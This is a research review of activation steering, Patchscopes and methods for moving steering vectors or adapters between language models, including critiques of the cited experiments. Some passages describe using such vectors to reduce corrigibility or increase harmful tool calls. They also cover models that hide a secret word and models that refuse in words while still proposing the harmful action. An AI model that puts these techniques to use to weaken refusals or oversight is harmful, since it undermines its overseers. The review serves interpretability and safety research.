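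Another cause is that the questions may not share a direction. Suppose two questions each give a difference of (0, 3) and a third gives (0, −1). The average is about (0, 1.67), so adding the vector pushes the third question the wrong way. Braun and colleagues found that steering was stronger and more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions and when $d'$ was high. In a longer study, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) concludes that a single direction is too simple to represent many behaviours.

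This pattern also holds beyond Llama 2. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) tested six Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama models on 38 datasets. They divided the squared length of the steering vector by the total variance within the two groups of activations. This ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability. In artificial activations that they built with a known behaviour direction, the ratio was high mainly when the computed vector pointed close to that direction. A developer can therefore use the ratio to check whether a vector is likely to work before steering, though a correlation does not guarantee success for a particular behaviour.

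How well steering works seems to depend more on the behaviour and its dataset than on the model. Tan and colleagues found that datasets easy to steer in Llama were usually easy to steer in Qwen too, with a rank correlation of 0.77.

Even a good steering vector is imprecise, because it changes thousands of numbers at once. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) changed single numbers in the output of one attention head, a subunit of a layer's attention part. On yes-or-no questions, Llama 2 7B scored 70.5 per cent without steering and 73.7 per cent when they steered the head's whole output with an existing method. Changing only the 84th number gave 74.5 per cent, while changing some of the others made the model worse. The small advantage over steering the whole output may be partly luck, since they tried about 32 numbers and this was a particularly good one.

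### Steering on new prompts and tasks

A vector computed from one set of questions may not work on others. When Tan and colleagues added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, the vectors usually still worked, but their effect was weaker on average. They carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with the original and changed prompts. This is inconvenient because people often want to steer a model towards something it does not normally do.

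Hao and colleagues tested a larger shift from the training data. They wrote 540 questions like those users might ask, such as whether leaders should centralise decisions in a crisis, and had Llama 3 70B grade the answers. Steering made no clear difference. Panickssery and colleagues had seen effects on free text, but they made most of their open-ended questions by removing the options from multiple-choice questions in the same datasets, so their test was much closer to the training data. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) also reports significant drops when vectors computed from prompts that elicit a style were used for summaries and emails.

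Hundia and colleagues computed steering vectors from whole written answers instead of answer letters, and found that $d'$ still identified good layers. However, the position of an answer's activation along the steering vector did not reliably predict whether steering would succeed on that answer.

The broadest study of reliability concerns related methods and did not test contrastive activation addition. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) examined up to 36 models from 14 families. They tested three methods:

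- DoLa compares the token probabilities at the last layer with those at an earlier layer, in order to favour factual answers. It clearly helped the first Llama model and mostly helped Pythia, but made little difference or did harm in the other eight models tested.
- Function vectors add up the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with worked examples. The aim is to make the model perform the task without examples. With the default settings, they reached at least 90 per cent of the accuracy obtained with five examples in only 20 per cent of combinations of model and task. An extensive search for better settings raised this to 52 per cent.
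- In-context task vectors replace an activation with one computed from worked examples. They reached the same level in 35 per cent of combinations.

The tasks were mostly simple, such as giving antonyms, capitals and translations, so the results don't apply directly to vectors for corrigibility or refusal. But they show that a method that works in a few models can do badly in others, even when experimenters compute a new vector for each model.

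### Why a vector from one model does not work in another

Using the same vector in a different model is even harder because, as with all activations, width and internal coordinates can differ between models. Among the models Raj tested, for example, a vector of 4,096 numbers from Llama 3.1 8B doesn't fit Qwen2.5 7B, whose activations have 3,584.

A steering vector can be added to another model of the same width, but equal width doesn't make it useful there. If the second model reverses the order in the two-number example, it stores the behaviour in its first number and the answer letter in its second. Adding the original vector, (0, 2), would push this model towards a letter and leave the behaviour unchanged. The correct vector is (2, 0). If a rotation $R$ turns the first model's activations into the second's, the second model needs $Rv$ in place of the original vector $v$. Without this rotation,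 $v$ would do almost nothing useful, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.016 in absolute value. A similarity of 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

Steering vectors can transfer between models with a common origin. When Panickssery and colleagues computed vectors in the Llama 2 7B base model and added them to the chat model, the chat model's behaviour changed significantly, especially at layers 10 to 15. As with task vectors, further training had evidently left most features roughly where they were. For unrelated models, researchers must either compute a new vector in each, as Raj did, or translate the old one with an alignment map.

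## What do Patchscopes transfer?

Patchscopes, like steering, change activations while a model runs, but they are used to find out what an activation contains. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) copy an activation from one run into a second run, and choose the second prompt so that the model's output describes what the activation contains.

### Copying an activation into another prompt

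Suppose we want to know whether a model has identified "Alexander the Great" by layer 5. We run the model on the name and record the residual stream at the last token, "Great", after layer 5. We then run it on "Tell me facts about X" and replace the activation at X after layer 5 with the recorded one. The model runs the remaining layers and generates text. If it describes an ancient ruler, the activation contained enough to identify him. If it describes Great Britain, the activation probably reflected little more than the word "Great".

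If $h$ is the recorded activation and $\bar h$ the one it replaces, the operation is

$$\bar h \leftarrow f(h)$$

Five choices define a Patchscope for a given activation:

| Choice | In the example |
|---|---|
| Target prompt | "Tell me facts about X" |
| Position in that prompt | The token X |
| Map $f$ | None, the activation is copied unchanged |
| Target model | The same model |
| Target layer | Layer 5 |

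Some older tools are special cases of Patchscopes. The logit lens, for example, multiplies an activation from a middle layer by the output matrix $W_U$ to see which tokens it makes most likely. This amounts to copying the activation into the last layer, where the target prompt no longer affects the output.

To study how models process names, Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a target prompt with three names and their descriptions, followed by "x". They tested "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B, a chat model based on Meta's first Llama. With activations from layers 1 and 2, the model described a country in the United Kingdom. With activations from layer 5, it described the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and with those from layer 6, it named Diana. The activation at "Wales" gradually included more information from the earlier words.

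The replacement is incomplete because the layers before the target layer still process the original "x", and later tokens can draw on those activations. When the team patched "Paris Hilton" into layer 7, the model described a placeholder for a variable instead of Paris Hilton.

### Content and disposition

A Patchscope transfers the content of a single input, such as the identity of Diana, so that someone can read it. It copies the activation from that input without subtracting anything. A steering vector, by contrast, is averaged over many inputs and is meant to give the model a tendency, such as refusing more often, on inputs it has not seen.

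The same copying operation can transfer a disposition if the activation contains one. For example, an in-context task vector may lead the model to give antonyms or capitals for new words. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) describes a way to test whether copied activations carry a disposition or only information about the original question. The method copies activations from a run that reasons step by step about one question into a run that answers a different question directly. If this moves the second run towards the output that step-by-step reasoning would give, some of the copied signal must be reusable across questions.

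The 2024 Patchscopes experiments mostly involved reading predictions, facts and names from activations. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore describe them poorly when they cite Patchscopes among methods for controlling surface behaviour such as toxicity and style. Patchscopes don't really belong in a comparison of ways to give a target model a new behaviour. The "yes" for working across sizes means that one model can help to read another's activations, not that it acquires the other's skills. The method is still a useful reference point, because reading activations across models requires the same kind of alignment map as steering across models.

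### Reading one model's activations with another

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested whether a larger model could be used to interpret the activations of a smaller one from the same family. They paired Vicuna 7B with Vicuna 13B, and Pythia 6.9B with Pythia 12B. They translated the activations with an affine map, $f(h) = Ah + b$, fitting $A$ and $b$ by least squares on 10,000 unlabelled excerpts from a general text collection.

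The first test measured how often the larger model recovered the original next-token prediction from a translated activation. The best combinations of layers reached about 70 per cent for Vicuna and 80 per cent for Pythia. Copying into an early layer of the larger model worked best.

In the second test, the models described 200 well-known and 200 obscure subjects, and the team measured word overlap with Wikipedia's descriptions. Vicuna 13B generally described the 7B model's activations better than the 7B model did. In Pythia, the smaller model described its own activations better than the larger model described its own, and using the larger model to describe the smaller one's activations did not improve the results. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that the larger Pythia model may be more focused on predicting the next token than on interpreting the input.

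In newer methods that train the reader, a larger reader also helps only sometimes. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), a single Qwen3 reader with 4 billion weights explained activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B about as well as those models explained their own. Larger readers did not reliably do better. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) connects a reader with 27 billion weights to smaller models through lightweight adapters, which improved explanations of individual features (directions in activation space) for a model with 1 billion weights but not for one with 4 billion.

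### Whose knowledge does a description contain?

A better description may come from information already stored in the model that receives the activation. If the activation contains only enough to identify Diana, a model with more information about her can supply the other details. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers after the patch can add information.

Patchscopes were significantly more accurate than probes, which are classifiers trained on activations, on 6 of 12 kinds of fact in the model GPT-J. For company chief executives, Patchscopes scored 47.8 per cent and probes 5.0 per cent. But the comparison is inconclusive because the two methods were tested differently. A probe could choose only among answers that appeared in its training data, and few companies share a chief executive, so the right answer would often have been missing. A Patchscope also counted as correct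 if the answer appeared with any target layer, while a probe had one attempt.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compared Patchscopes with giving the reader model the original text. On six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency, Llama 3.1 8B answered 64 per cent of questions correctly from the text and 38 per cent through Patchscopes. For Ministral 8B the figures were 68 and 27 per cent. Success on such questions therefore doesn't show that Patchscopes has extracted anything beyond the identity of the subject.

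They then trained models on facts about invented people, such as their favourite food. When only the inspected model had learned these facts, Patchscopes recovered none of them. When the reader was trained on such facts as well, accuracy was between 18 and 47 per cent, depending on the kind of fact. It was just as high, at 24 to 50 per cent, when only the reader had learned them. Some of the correct answers may be luck, since each kind of fact had at most ten possible answers and the reader had one attempt per layer. Even so, the reader's answers did not depend on what the inspected model had learned.

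Reading across model families was also weak. With a fitted affine map from Llama to Ministral and a single pair of layers, Patchscopes scored between 0 and 14 per cent on the six kinds of fact. Within Llama, the same setting gave 4 to 22 per cent.

### The two-step reasoning test

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also used patching to correct a model's answers. One prompt they asked it to complete was "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script". Answering takes two steps, from the product to Microsoft and from Microsoft to Satya Nadella. A model can sometimes do each step separately but fail to combine them.

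The method splits the question into two prompts. It runs the model on "the company that created Visual Basic Script" and records the activation at the last token, which should represent Microsoft by then. It then runs the model on "The current CEO of", replaces the activation at the last token with the recorded one, and lets the model continue.

The team generated 1,104 two-step questions and kept the 46 for which Vicuna 13B could do both steps separately. Patching gave the right answer to 50 per cent of these questions, compared with 35.71 per cent for chain-of-thought prompting ("Let's think step by step") and 19.57 per cent for plain generation.

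The comparison favours patching. Patching was credited with solving a question if any combination of source and target layers produced the answer. Vicuna 13B has 40 layers, so patching had up to 1,600 attempts at each question, while each of the other methods had one. Chain-of-thought prompting also had to reach the answer within 20 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning. The sample is small, at 46 questions, and narrow, since 33 of them start by identifying a country from a food. The 35.71 per cent score for chain-of-thought prompting does not match a whole number of questions out of 46, so the team may have scored that method on a different number, such as 42, where 15 correct answers would give that percentage.

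Patching also needed information that the other methods did not receive. The experimenters built the questions from known parts, so they could specify where to split each question, which part to resolve first and where to insert the result. For an ordinary question, someone would have to work this out, or another program would have to learn to do it. Someone would also have to choose the layers in advance. Most of the successes came from patching into layers 6 to 16. Later layers worked less well, probably because the model had already processed "The current CEO of" by then.

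Ghandeharioun and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept, not as a competitor to chain-of-thought prompting. The test scores answers to questions, as an extrinsic evaluation does, but it moves an intermediate result within one model. Patching one two-step question does not make the model better at the next, which needs its own patch.

### Steering towards an answer that the logit lens cannot find

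A vector can also change what a model does without containing a readable answer. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors, computed here as the average activation on prompts with worked examples minus the average on prompts without them. For each of 12 simple tasks on each of six models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Nadaf tested whether adding the vector produced correct answers, and whether the logit lens placed the right answer among the top ten tokens at any layer of an unsteered run.

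A method counted as successful if its accuracy was above 10 per cent. Steering and the logit lens both succeeded in 58 of the 72 combinations. In three combinations the lens succeeded and steering failed, and in ten steering succeeded and the lens failed. A small neural network trained to find the answers in the activations succeeded in five of those ten.

The largest gaps may come partly from the scoring. On country capitals in the Llama 3.1 8B base model, steering reached 88.0 per cent, while the lens reached at most 5.6 per cent, at the last layer, where it gives the model's own next-token prediction. Steering was scored on whether the capital appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, but the lens was scored on the next token alone, so an answer that began one token late would count only for steering.

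Nadaf got better evidence by multiplying the vectors themselves by the output matrix. The top tokens were mostly unrelated word fragments, even for vectors that steered with more than 90 per cent accuracy. This suggests the vectors work more like an instruction to name the capital, which later layers carry out, than like the name of a particular city.

### VERS: steering through written explanations

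Natural language autoencoders can both read activations and construct new ones. One model, the verbalizer, describes an activation in words, and another, the reconstructor, rebuilds the activation from the description. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies them to the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's. The fine-tuned models had learned to conceal a secret word, and the descriptions revealed it for most of them. Activation-based transfer methods move the same kind of difference between models.

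In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) trained an autoencoder on Qwen3 1.7B and tested whether it also worked on activations from larger Qwen3 models. An affine map translated each of these activations into the small model's space. The verbalizer described it, the reconstructor rebuilt it, and a second map translated the result back. The table shows the share of variance recovered, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation.

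| Model being read | With maps and written description | With maps alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.632 (no maps needed) | – |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.334 | 0.584 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0.386 | 0.686 |

The maps alone preserve more than half the variance, which means the autoencoder loses much of the remaining information when it turns the activation into text and back. These figures are for web and chat text. On reasoning text, the autoencoder recovered only 0.304 even from its own model.

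The descriptions also contained little specific to the larger models. Vitenko compared the small model with each larger one at about 964 paragraph breaks in the same texts, where the models differed in how likely they were to start doubting their work. Differences between the descriptions correlated only weakly with this gap (0.07 to 0.19). The descriptions mostly reflected the text that both models had processed, which fits the findings of Li and colleagues.

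Steering worked better. Vitenko took 35 points in one solution where the 1.7B model was about to question its work, and edited the description of each to predict that the solution would continue instead of predicting doubt. The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into activations, and the steering vector was the average difference between the two sets of activations.

Adding this vector at paragraph breaks shortened the 1.7B model's answers on GSM8K by 45.8 per cent and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. A prompt asking for concise answers shortened them by 34.9 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy. On competition problems, the vector cut the model's accuracy by 7 points. With affine maps and a strength tuned for each model, the same vector also shortened the answers of Qwen3 models with up to 235 billion weights, even though the autoencoder could only partly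 read the larger models it was tested on. Steering needs only one useful direction to survive the translation, which is much less of the activation than a faithful description needs.

The wording of an edit does not reliably predict its effect. Vitenko built a second vector by editing the same descriptions to predict "Wait, let me double-check that," but it caused no clear increase in doubt. Subtracting the first vector nearly doubled the number of paragraphs that expressed doubt, from 28.7 to 53.2 per answer. Vitenko did not test whether the descriptions of real activations were necessary, so hand-written sentences passed through the reconstructor might have worked as well.

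## Can a steering direction be moved to a different model?

Computing a steering vector takes examples of the behaviour, and choosing its layer and strength takes many trial runs. Doing this once in a small model and reusing the vector in other models would save work. Balasubramanian and colleagues list this approach in their table as activation intervention.

### Copying a vector without translation

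Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both have activations of 4,096 numbers, so a vector from either model can be added to the other without conversion. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in both directions with the chat versions, using the seven behaviours from Panickssery and colleagues. In 10 of the 14 cases, the copied vector made the intended answer less likely than it was without steering.

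Thirteen of the fourteen results were between 44 and 57 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from choosing between two answers at random. The four apparent improvements all started below 50 per cent, so they probably also reflect a loss of preference between the answers. Passing vectors through a random matrix had much the same effect.

The base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B can share steering vectors, but Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 come from separate pre-training runs, so a vector needs to be translated between them.

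### Fitting an alignment map

To build an alignment map, one runs the same texts through both models and records the activations at one chosen layer in each. If the tokenizers split the texts differently, one can use only the last token of each text. With $x_i$ as the source's activation for text $i$ and $y_i$ as the target's, least squares finds the matrix $A$ and the bias $b$ that bring the two sets closest together:

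$$\min_{A,\,b}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert A x_i + b - y_i\rVert^2, \qquad \tilde v = A v$$

The second formula translates the steering vector $v$. The matrix has one row for each number in the target model's activations and one column for each number in the source model's, so the models can differ in width. The texts don't need labels, although computing $v$ in the source model usually requires them.

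Suppose the source has two numbers per activation and the target has three.

| Text | Source activation | Target activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (5, 1, 2) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (5, 2, 2) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (8, 1, 3) |

The first text gives the bias, (5, 1, 2). Raising the source's first number by 1 adds (0, 1, 0) to the target's activation, and raising its second number by 1 adds (3, 0, 1). The steering vector (0, 2) therefore becomes (6, 0, 2). Real activations never fit a map exactly, so least squares finds the one with the smallest total squared error.

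There is a reason to expect a linear map to work at all. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, suppose that models trained on similar data learn the same features, and that each model stores them linearly in its own space. If $c$ lists how strongly each feature is active in a text, then

$$x = M_S\,c + b_S, \qquad y = M_T\,c + b_T$$

where $M_S$ and $M_T$ are the two models' ways of storing the features. If one can recover $c$ from $x$, substituting it into the second equation makes $y$ a linear function of $x$ plus a constant. A small model may store too few features, or pack them too tightly, for full recovery. The map then loses whatever the small model does not represent.

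### Why a direction usually needs no bias

A steering vector is a difference between activations, and the bias cancels when one subtracts:

$$(A h_+ + b) - (A h_- + b) = A(h_+ - h_-)$$

In the example, adding the bias to the translated vector would give (11, 1, 4), and adding it to the opposite vector would give (−1, 1, 0). These results no longer point in opposite directions, so reversing the source vector would not reverse its effect.

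*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) and *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) both drop the bias for this reason. Bello and colleagues keep it, so their $Av + b$ adds the same component to every behaviour's vector. They don't explain the choice, and it is hard to justify if $v$ is a difference. Huang and colleagues fit a map without a bias, so $A$ also has to account for the fixed offset between the two models' activations.

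### L-Cross modulation across eleven concepts

Huang and colleagues call their method L-Cross modulation. They tested it on the seven behaviours above and on fairness, harmfulness, happiness and fear, moving vectors between the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. At first they fitted each map on the same contrasting texts that had produced the steering vector.

A vector from Qwen2 raised Llama 2's average probability for the corrigible answer from 63.8 to 91.4 per cent, while Llama 2's own vector raised it to 91.2 per cent. In all 42 multiple-choice comparisons, the transferred vector scored within about two percentage points of the target model's own.

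This agreement is probably built into the method. A linear map can usually fit $n$ activations exactly when $n$ is smaller than the source's width. Panickssery and colleagues' sets have at most 1,000 questions per behaviour, which gives at most 2,000 activations, and the source models have 3,584 or 4,096 numbers per activation. If $A$ turns each source activation $x_i$ into exactly the right target activation $y_i$, then

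$$A v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(A x_i^+ - A x_i^-\right) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(y_i^+ - y_i^-\right)$$

The right-hand side is the steering vector one would compute in the target directly, so the source contributes nothing.

A second experiment avoids this problem by fitting each map on texts about a different concept. Steering then made the intended answer more likely in 38 of 42 multiple-choice comparisons. When GPT-4o mini rated open-ended answers for the same behaviours, the rating rose in only 26 of 42 cases. For the other four concepts, 22 of 24 results moved in the intended direction. The paper counts 17 failures in 216 cases, but its table has 108 results, 22 of them worse than without steering.

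A map fitted on one concept can therefore transfer the steering direction for another, at least for choices between two answers. Huang and colleagues also found that the maps fitted on different behaviours were numerically similar. This is weaker evidence for a universal map than it seems, because all seven behaviours use the same question format.

They also moved a harmfulness vector from a Qwen2 model with 0.5 billion weights to the 7B model. The vector produced harmful answers in at most 54 per cent of cases in the small model, but in 86 or 88 per cent in the larger one (the paper gives both figures). A model that responds weakly to a direction can therefore still be a useful source. But they again fitted the map on texts about the concept, so the larger model's activations helped determine the vector.

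### From Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B

Fitting the map on general text unrelated to the behaviour is a stricter test. Bello and colleagues used ten million tokens of such text to fit a map between the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2, an open model family from Google. They computed steering vectors for 13 behaviours in the 2B model, using datasets from Tan and colleagues' study of steering reliability, and translated them for the 9B model.

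For every question, they measured how strongly the 9B model preferred the intended answer when steered with its own vector and when steered with the translated one. The correlation between the two measurements averaged 0.88 over the 13 behaviours, ranging from 0.73 for preferring immediate rewards to 0.98 for believing that no humans are watching.

These correlations don't show that the transferred vectors changed behaviour. Even without steering, the model prefers the intended answer much more strongly on some questions than on others, and mild steering preserves most of that pattern. Two vectors with no effect would give a correlation of 1. A comparison with a random vector would have been more informative. Bello and colleagues also report that a transferred direction for refusal had about the same effect as the 9B model's own direction.

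Their other experiment used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained a map from the small model's features directly to the large model's activations. This map steered the 9B model better than a map between the two models' activations did on three behaviours: writing in capitals, mentioning dogs and writing in French. Part of the loss in a transfer may therefore come from reading features out of the small model's activations.

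According to Bello and colleagues, a concurrent study by Oozeer and colleagues mainly used a nonlinear autoencoder to transfer steering vectors and reported mixed or negative results for affine maps.

### Model stitching and language steering

Chen and colleagues used the same pair of Gemma models but first checked how much information their map preserves. They tested this with model stitching, in which the first layers of one model process a text, the map translates the resulting activations, and the last layers of the other model predict the next token. They trained maps in both directions together, with a penalty if translating an activation to the other model and back did not restore it.

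The 2B and 9B models had prediction losses of 2.52 and 2.36 on web text (lower is better). Starting in the 2B model and finishing in the 9B model gave a loss of 3.28, worse than either model alone, while the opposite order gave 2.73. The map therefore loses a good deal of information when translating from the small model to the large one.

They then tried to make each model answer in another language without asking it to. For each of 20 European languages, they computed a direction by subtracting the average activation on English text from the average on text in that language. When steering, they set each activation's component along this direction to its usual value for the language, instead of adding a fixed amount. The table shows what percentage of 163 answers were in the intended language, for seven of the 20 languages.

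| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Danish | 42 | 25 | 65 | 14 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |

German and Spanish transfer well in both directions. Czech barely transfers, although each model's own Czech vector works about half the time. Across all 20 languages, the 2B model answered in the intended language 54 per cent of the time with its own vectors and 29 per cent with vectors from the 9B model.

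The transferred French vector beats the 9B model's own by 60 points, which is odd. The same happens in Italian, Dutch and Portuguese. The 9B model's own vectors score below 10 per cent for nine consecutive languages in the paper's alphabetical list, from French to Romanian, while the 2B model's vectors work well for most of them. This looks more like a fault in the run than a property of the languages, so these results are poor evidence that a transferred vector can outperform a native one.

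Languages that are more common in web text transferred better, probably because Chen and colleagues fitted the map on overwhelmingly English web text. If the activations from that text hardly vary along the direction for Czech, least squares has almost no information about how to map it. Adding Czech text might fix the problem, though they did not test this.

They suspect a similar problem in another experiment, where vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well between the instruction-tuned Gemma models. These vectors came from the last token of a chat prompt. Chat prompts have special markers for the start and end of each turn, and the web text used to fit the map did not include these markers.

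### Anchor prompts as shared coordinates

Using a separate map for every pair of models is inconvenient when there are many models. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (Kim and Han, 2026) instead describes a direction by its similarity to the activations for 300 fixed prompts, called anchors. The anchors come from standard test sets and cover facts, reasoning, sentiment and safety.

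For each model, the method subtracts the average anchor activation from every anchor activation and scales the results to length 1. A steering direction's coordinates are its cosine similarities with these scaled activations, one per anchor. The method rebuilds the direction in another model by adding up that model's scaled anchor activations, weighted by the coordinates. For example, if a direction has a similarity of 0.9 to a mathematics question and −0.2 to a film review, the new vector includes 0.9 times the target model's scaled activation for the question minus 0.2 times its scaled activation for the review.

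If the rows of $\hat X$ and $\hat Y$ are the scaled anchor activations in the source and the target, the whole procedure is

$$\tilde v = \hat Y^\top \hat X\, v$$

This is also a linear alignment map. With enough texts, ordinary least squares on centred activations would give $Y^\top X (X^\top X)^{-1}$, where the extra factor $(X^\top X)^{-1}$ corrects for source coordinates that vary strongly or vary together. Omitting this factor makes the map cruder but avoids a calculation that is unstable with few texts. In their tests, Kim and Han identified behaviours in a new model almost as well with 75 anchors as with 300.

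One study compared directions for ten traits or kinds of prompt in models from five developers. Directions for the same trait or kind of prompt had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 between pairs of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Phi-4. Similarity between Gemma 2 9B and the others averaged only 0.19, and was slightly negative for factual questions and scientific reasoning. Classifiers trained on the other models identified the right category for an average of 83 per cent of prompts in each of the first four models. In Gemma they were right for only 16 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing.

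For steering, the paper averaged the coordinates from the other four models and used them to rebuild the direction in Mistral. The following scores are for adding each vector at the highest strength tested. "Safe answers" means the share of answers a safety classifier accepted, which the paper calls the refusal rate.

| Test in Mistral 7B | No steering | Transferred vector | Own vector | Random vector |
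|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, WildJailbreak | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Safe answers, JailbreakBench | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Safe answers, XSTest | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Positive sentiment | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Correct answers, GSM8K | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

On XSTest, the gain over no steering was 0.14. The paper emphasises a larger shift of 0.46, which is the difference between subtracting the vector and adding it. The largest real improvement was on JailbreakBench, although a random vector produced almost half of it. For sentiment, the transferred vector had less than a third of the effect of Mistral's own vector.

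The mathematics direction did not make Mistral better at mathematics. At full strength, every vector, including the random one, ruined Mistral's accuracy. The direction represents how mathematics questions differ from others, which is enough to recognise a mathematics question but not to solve it.

Rebuilding a direction this way needs no labelled examples from the target model. But Kim and Han chose each model's layer by comparing directions across all five models, which requires labelled examples from Mistral. This choice of layers probably made little difference to identifying behaviours, since using the same relative depth in every model gave similar scores.

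### Command-V: moving a trained adapter

A steering vector adds the same change whatever the input. Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Command-V*, move a small trained component whose effect depends on the current activation. It adds

$$\Delta(h) = W_2^\top (W_1 h + b)$$

to an activation $h$, where $W_1$ reduces the activation to eight numbers and $W_2^\top$ expands them to full size again. Wang and colleagues train one such adapter at every other layer of the source while keeping the source's own weights fixed. The adapters act only on the last tokens of the prompt.

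Moving an adapter requires maps in both directions, because the adapter has to read an activation from its original model's space. For a target activation $h$, the new activation is

$$h' = h + C_{S\to T}\,\Delta\!\left(C_{T\to S}\,h\right)$$

One map converts the target model's activation into the source model's activation space, where the source's adapter computes a change. The other map converts that change back for the target. Wang and colleagues fit both maps by least squares on the last-token activations for 1,030 general user prompts. They match layers by relative depth, so layer 8 of a 16-layer model corresponds to layer 16 of a 32-layer model.

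In the first test, they trained adapters to refuse harmful requests hidden in fictional or hypothetical scenarios, then moved the adapters between Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the percentage of 2,000 harmful prompts that the model answered unsafely and the percentage of 221 harmless but similar-looking prompts that it refused.

| Target | Adapter | Unsafe answers | Harmless prompts refused |
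|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 36.9 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Trained on this model | 28.6 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Moved from the 3B model | 20.4 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 31.3 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Trained on this model | 12.2 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Moved from the 8B model | 16.4 | 14.5 |

The adapter from the 3B model protected the 8B model better than one trained on the 8B model directly, but it also caused more refusals of harmless prompts. The adapter moved from the 8B model to the 3B model was worse on both measures than one trained on the 3B model directly. Part of the transferred adapters' effect may be to make refusal more likely in general.

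The second test moved a tendency to reason before answering. Wang and colleagues trained adapters on 2,000 worked mathematics solutions and transferred them between models of different sizes within the Qwen2.5 and Llama families. They then asked the target model for a short answer in a fixed data format, which tends to make models skip the reasoning. All the models they tested improved markedly on problems with several arithmetic steps. The researchers report the largest gain, 50 per cent, for Qwen2.5 3B. Gains were smaller on a task that requires tracking objects as people swap them.

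The models also wrote longer answers, which suggests that the adapters worked by making them reason in writing. But up to 28.8 per cent of answers broke the required format, and some were in the wrong language or made no sense. Wang and colleagues note that they would have measured higher accuracy without the format requirement. The gains therefore show how much the adapter helps a model that would otherwise answer immediately, not how much it can improve a model's best performance.

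Adapters trained on common-sense questions or invented facts improved the source model only modestly and the target model hardly at all. Refusal and reasoning adapters also transferred less well between models with dissimilar architectures.

### PRISM: harmful tool calls in larger models

Bonás and colleagues ran the most careful test of moving a direction to a much larger model. They studied models that can use tools, such as a program for sorting job applications. Such a model may refuse a discriminatory request in words and still propose the tool call that would carry it out. The researchers looked for a direction that controls these calls in a small model and moved it to a larger one from the same family.

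They computed the direction from activations just before the answer, weighting each one by how far the model's rate of proposing a harmful call afterwards was above or below average. To build the map, they ran 1,536 harmless inputs through both models, reduced the activations to their 256 main directions, and then fitted the map. This makes the map low-rank, like the one in UNLOCK. They chose the steering strength separately for each target model, requiring that ordinary tool use not suffer much.

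Subtracting the direction reduced harmful calls from 18.6 to 10.9 per cent of responses in Ministral 3 14B, and from 48.4 to 13.0 per cent in Llama 3.1 70B. Accuracy on legitimate tool tasks fell by less than one percentage point in both models. Adding the direction increased harmful calls by 3.6 percentage points in Ministral, 27.5 in Llama and 76.0 in Qwen3.5 27B. The Llama results show that a vector from an 8B model can strongly affect a model almost nine times its size.

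However, the effect may not be specific to harmful behaviour. As a control, Bonás and colleagues shuffled the labels before computing a direction, which should remove any connection with harmful calls. Adding a direction computed this way to Llama 3.1 70B increased harmful calls by 46.5 points, far more than the transferred direction did. This may be because the direction still combines activations from real tool requests, so it can affect tool use generally. Random directions, a much less demanding control, changed the rate by at most 1.6 points.

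The estimated improvement also depends on which language model judges the answers. For Llama 3.1 70B, the estimated reduction in harmful calls ranged from 12.4 to 38.6 points across judges. Two of the judges, Claude and Grok, disagreed on 59 per cent of 952 responses, and no humans checked the labels.

Transfer was also not reliably better or worse than computing a direction in the target model itself. When Bonás and colleagues used each large model's own direction to increase harmful calls, the rise was 0.9 points in the Qwen model, 7.4 in the Ministral model and 76.8 in the Llama model. They applied the Llama model's own direction at twice the strength of the transferred one, so the difference between those two results may partly reflect strength.

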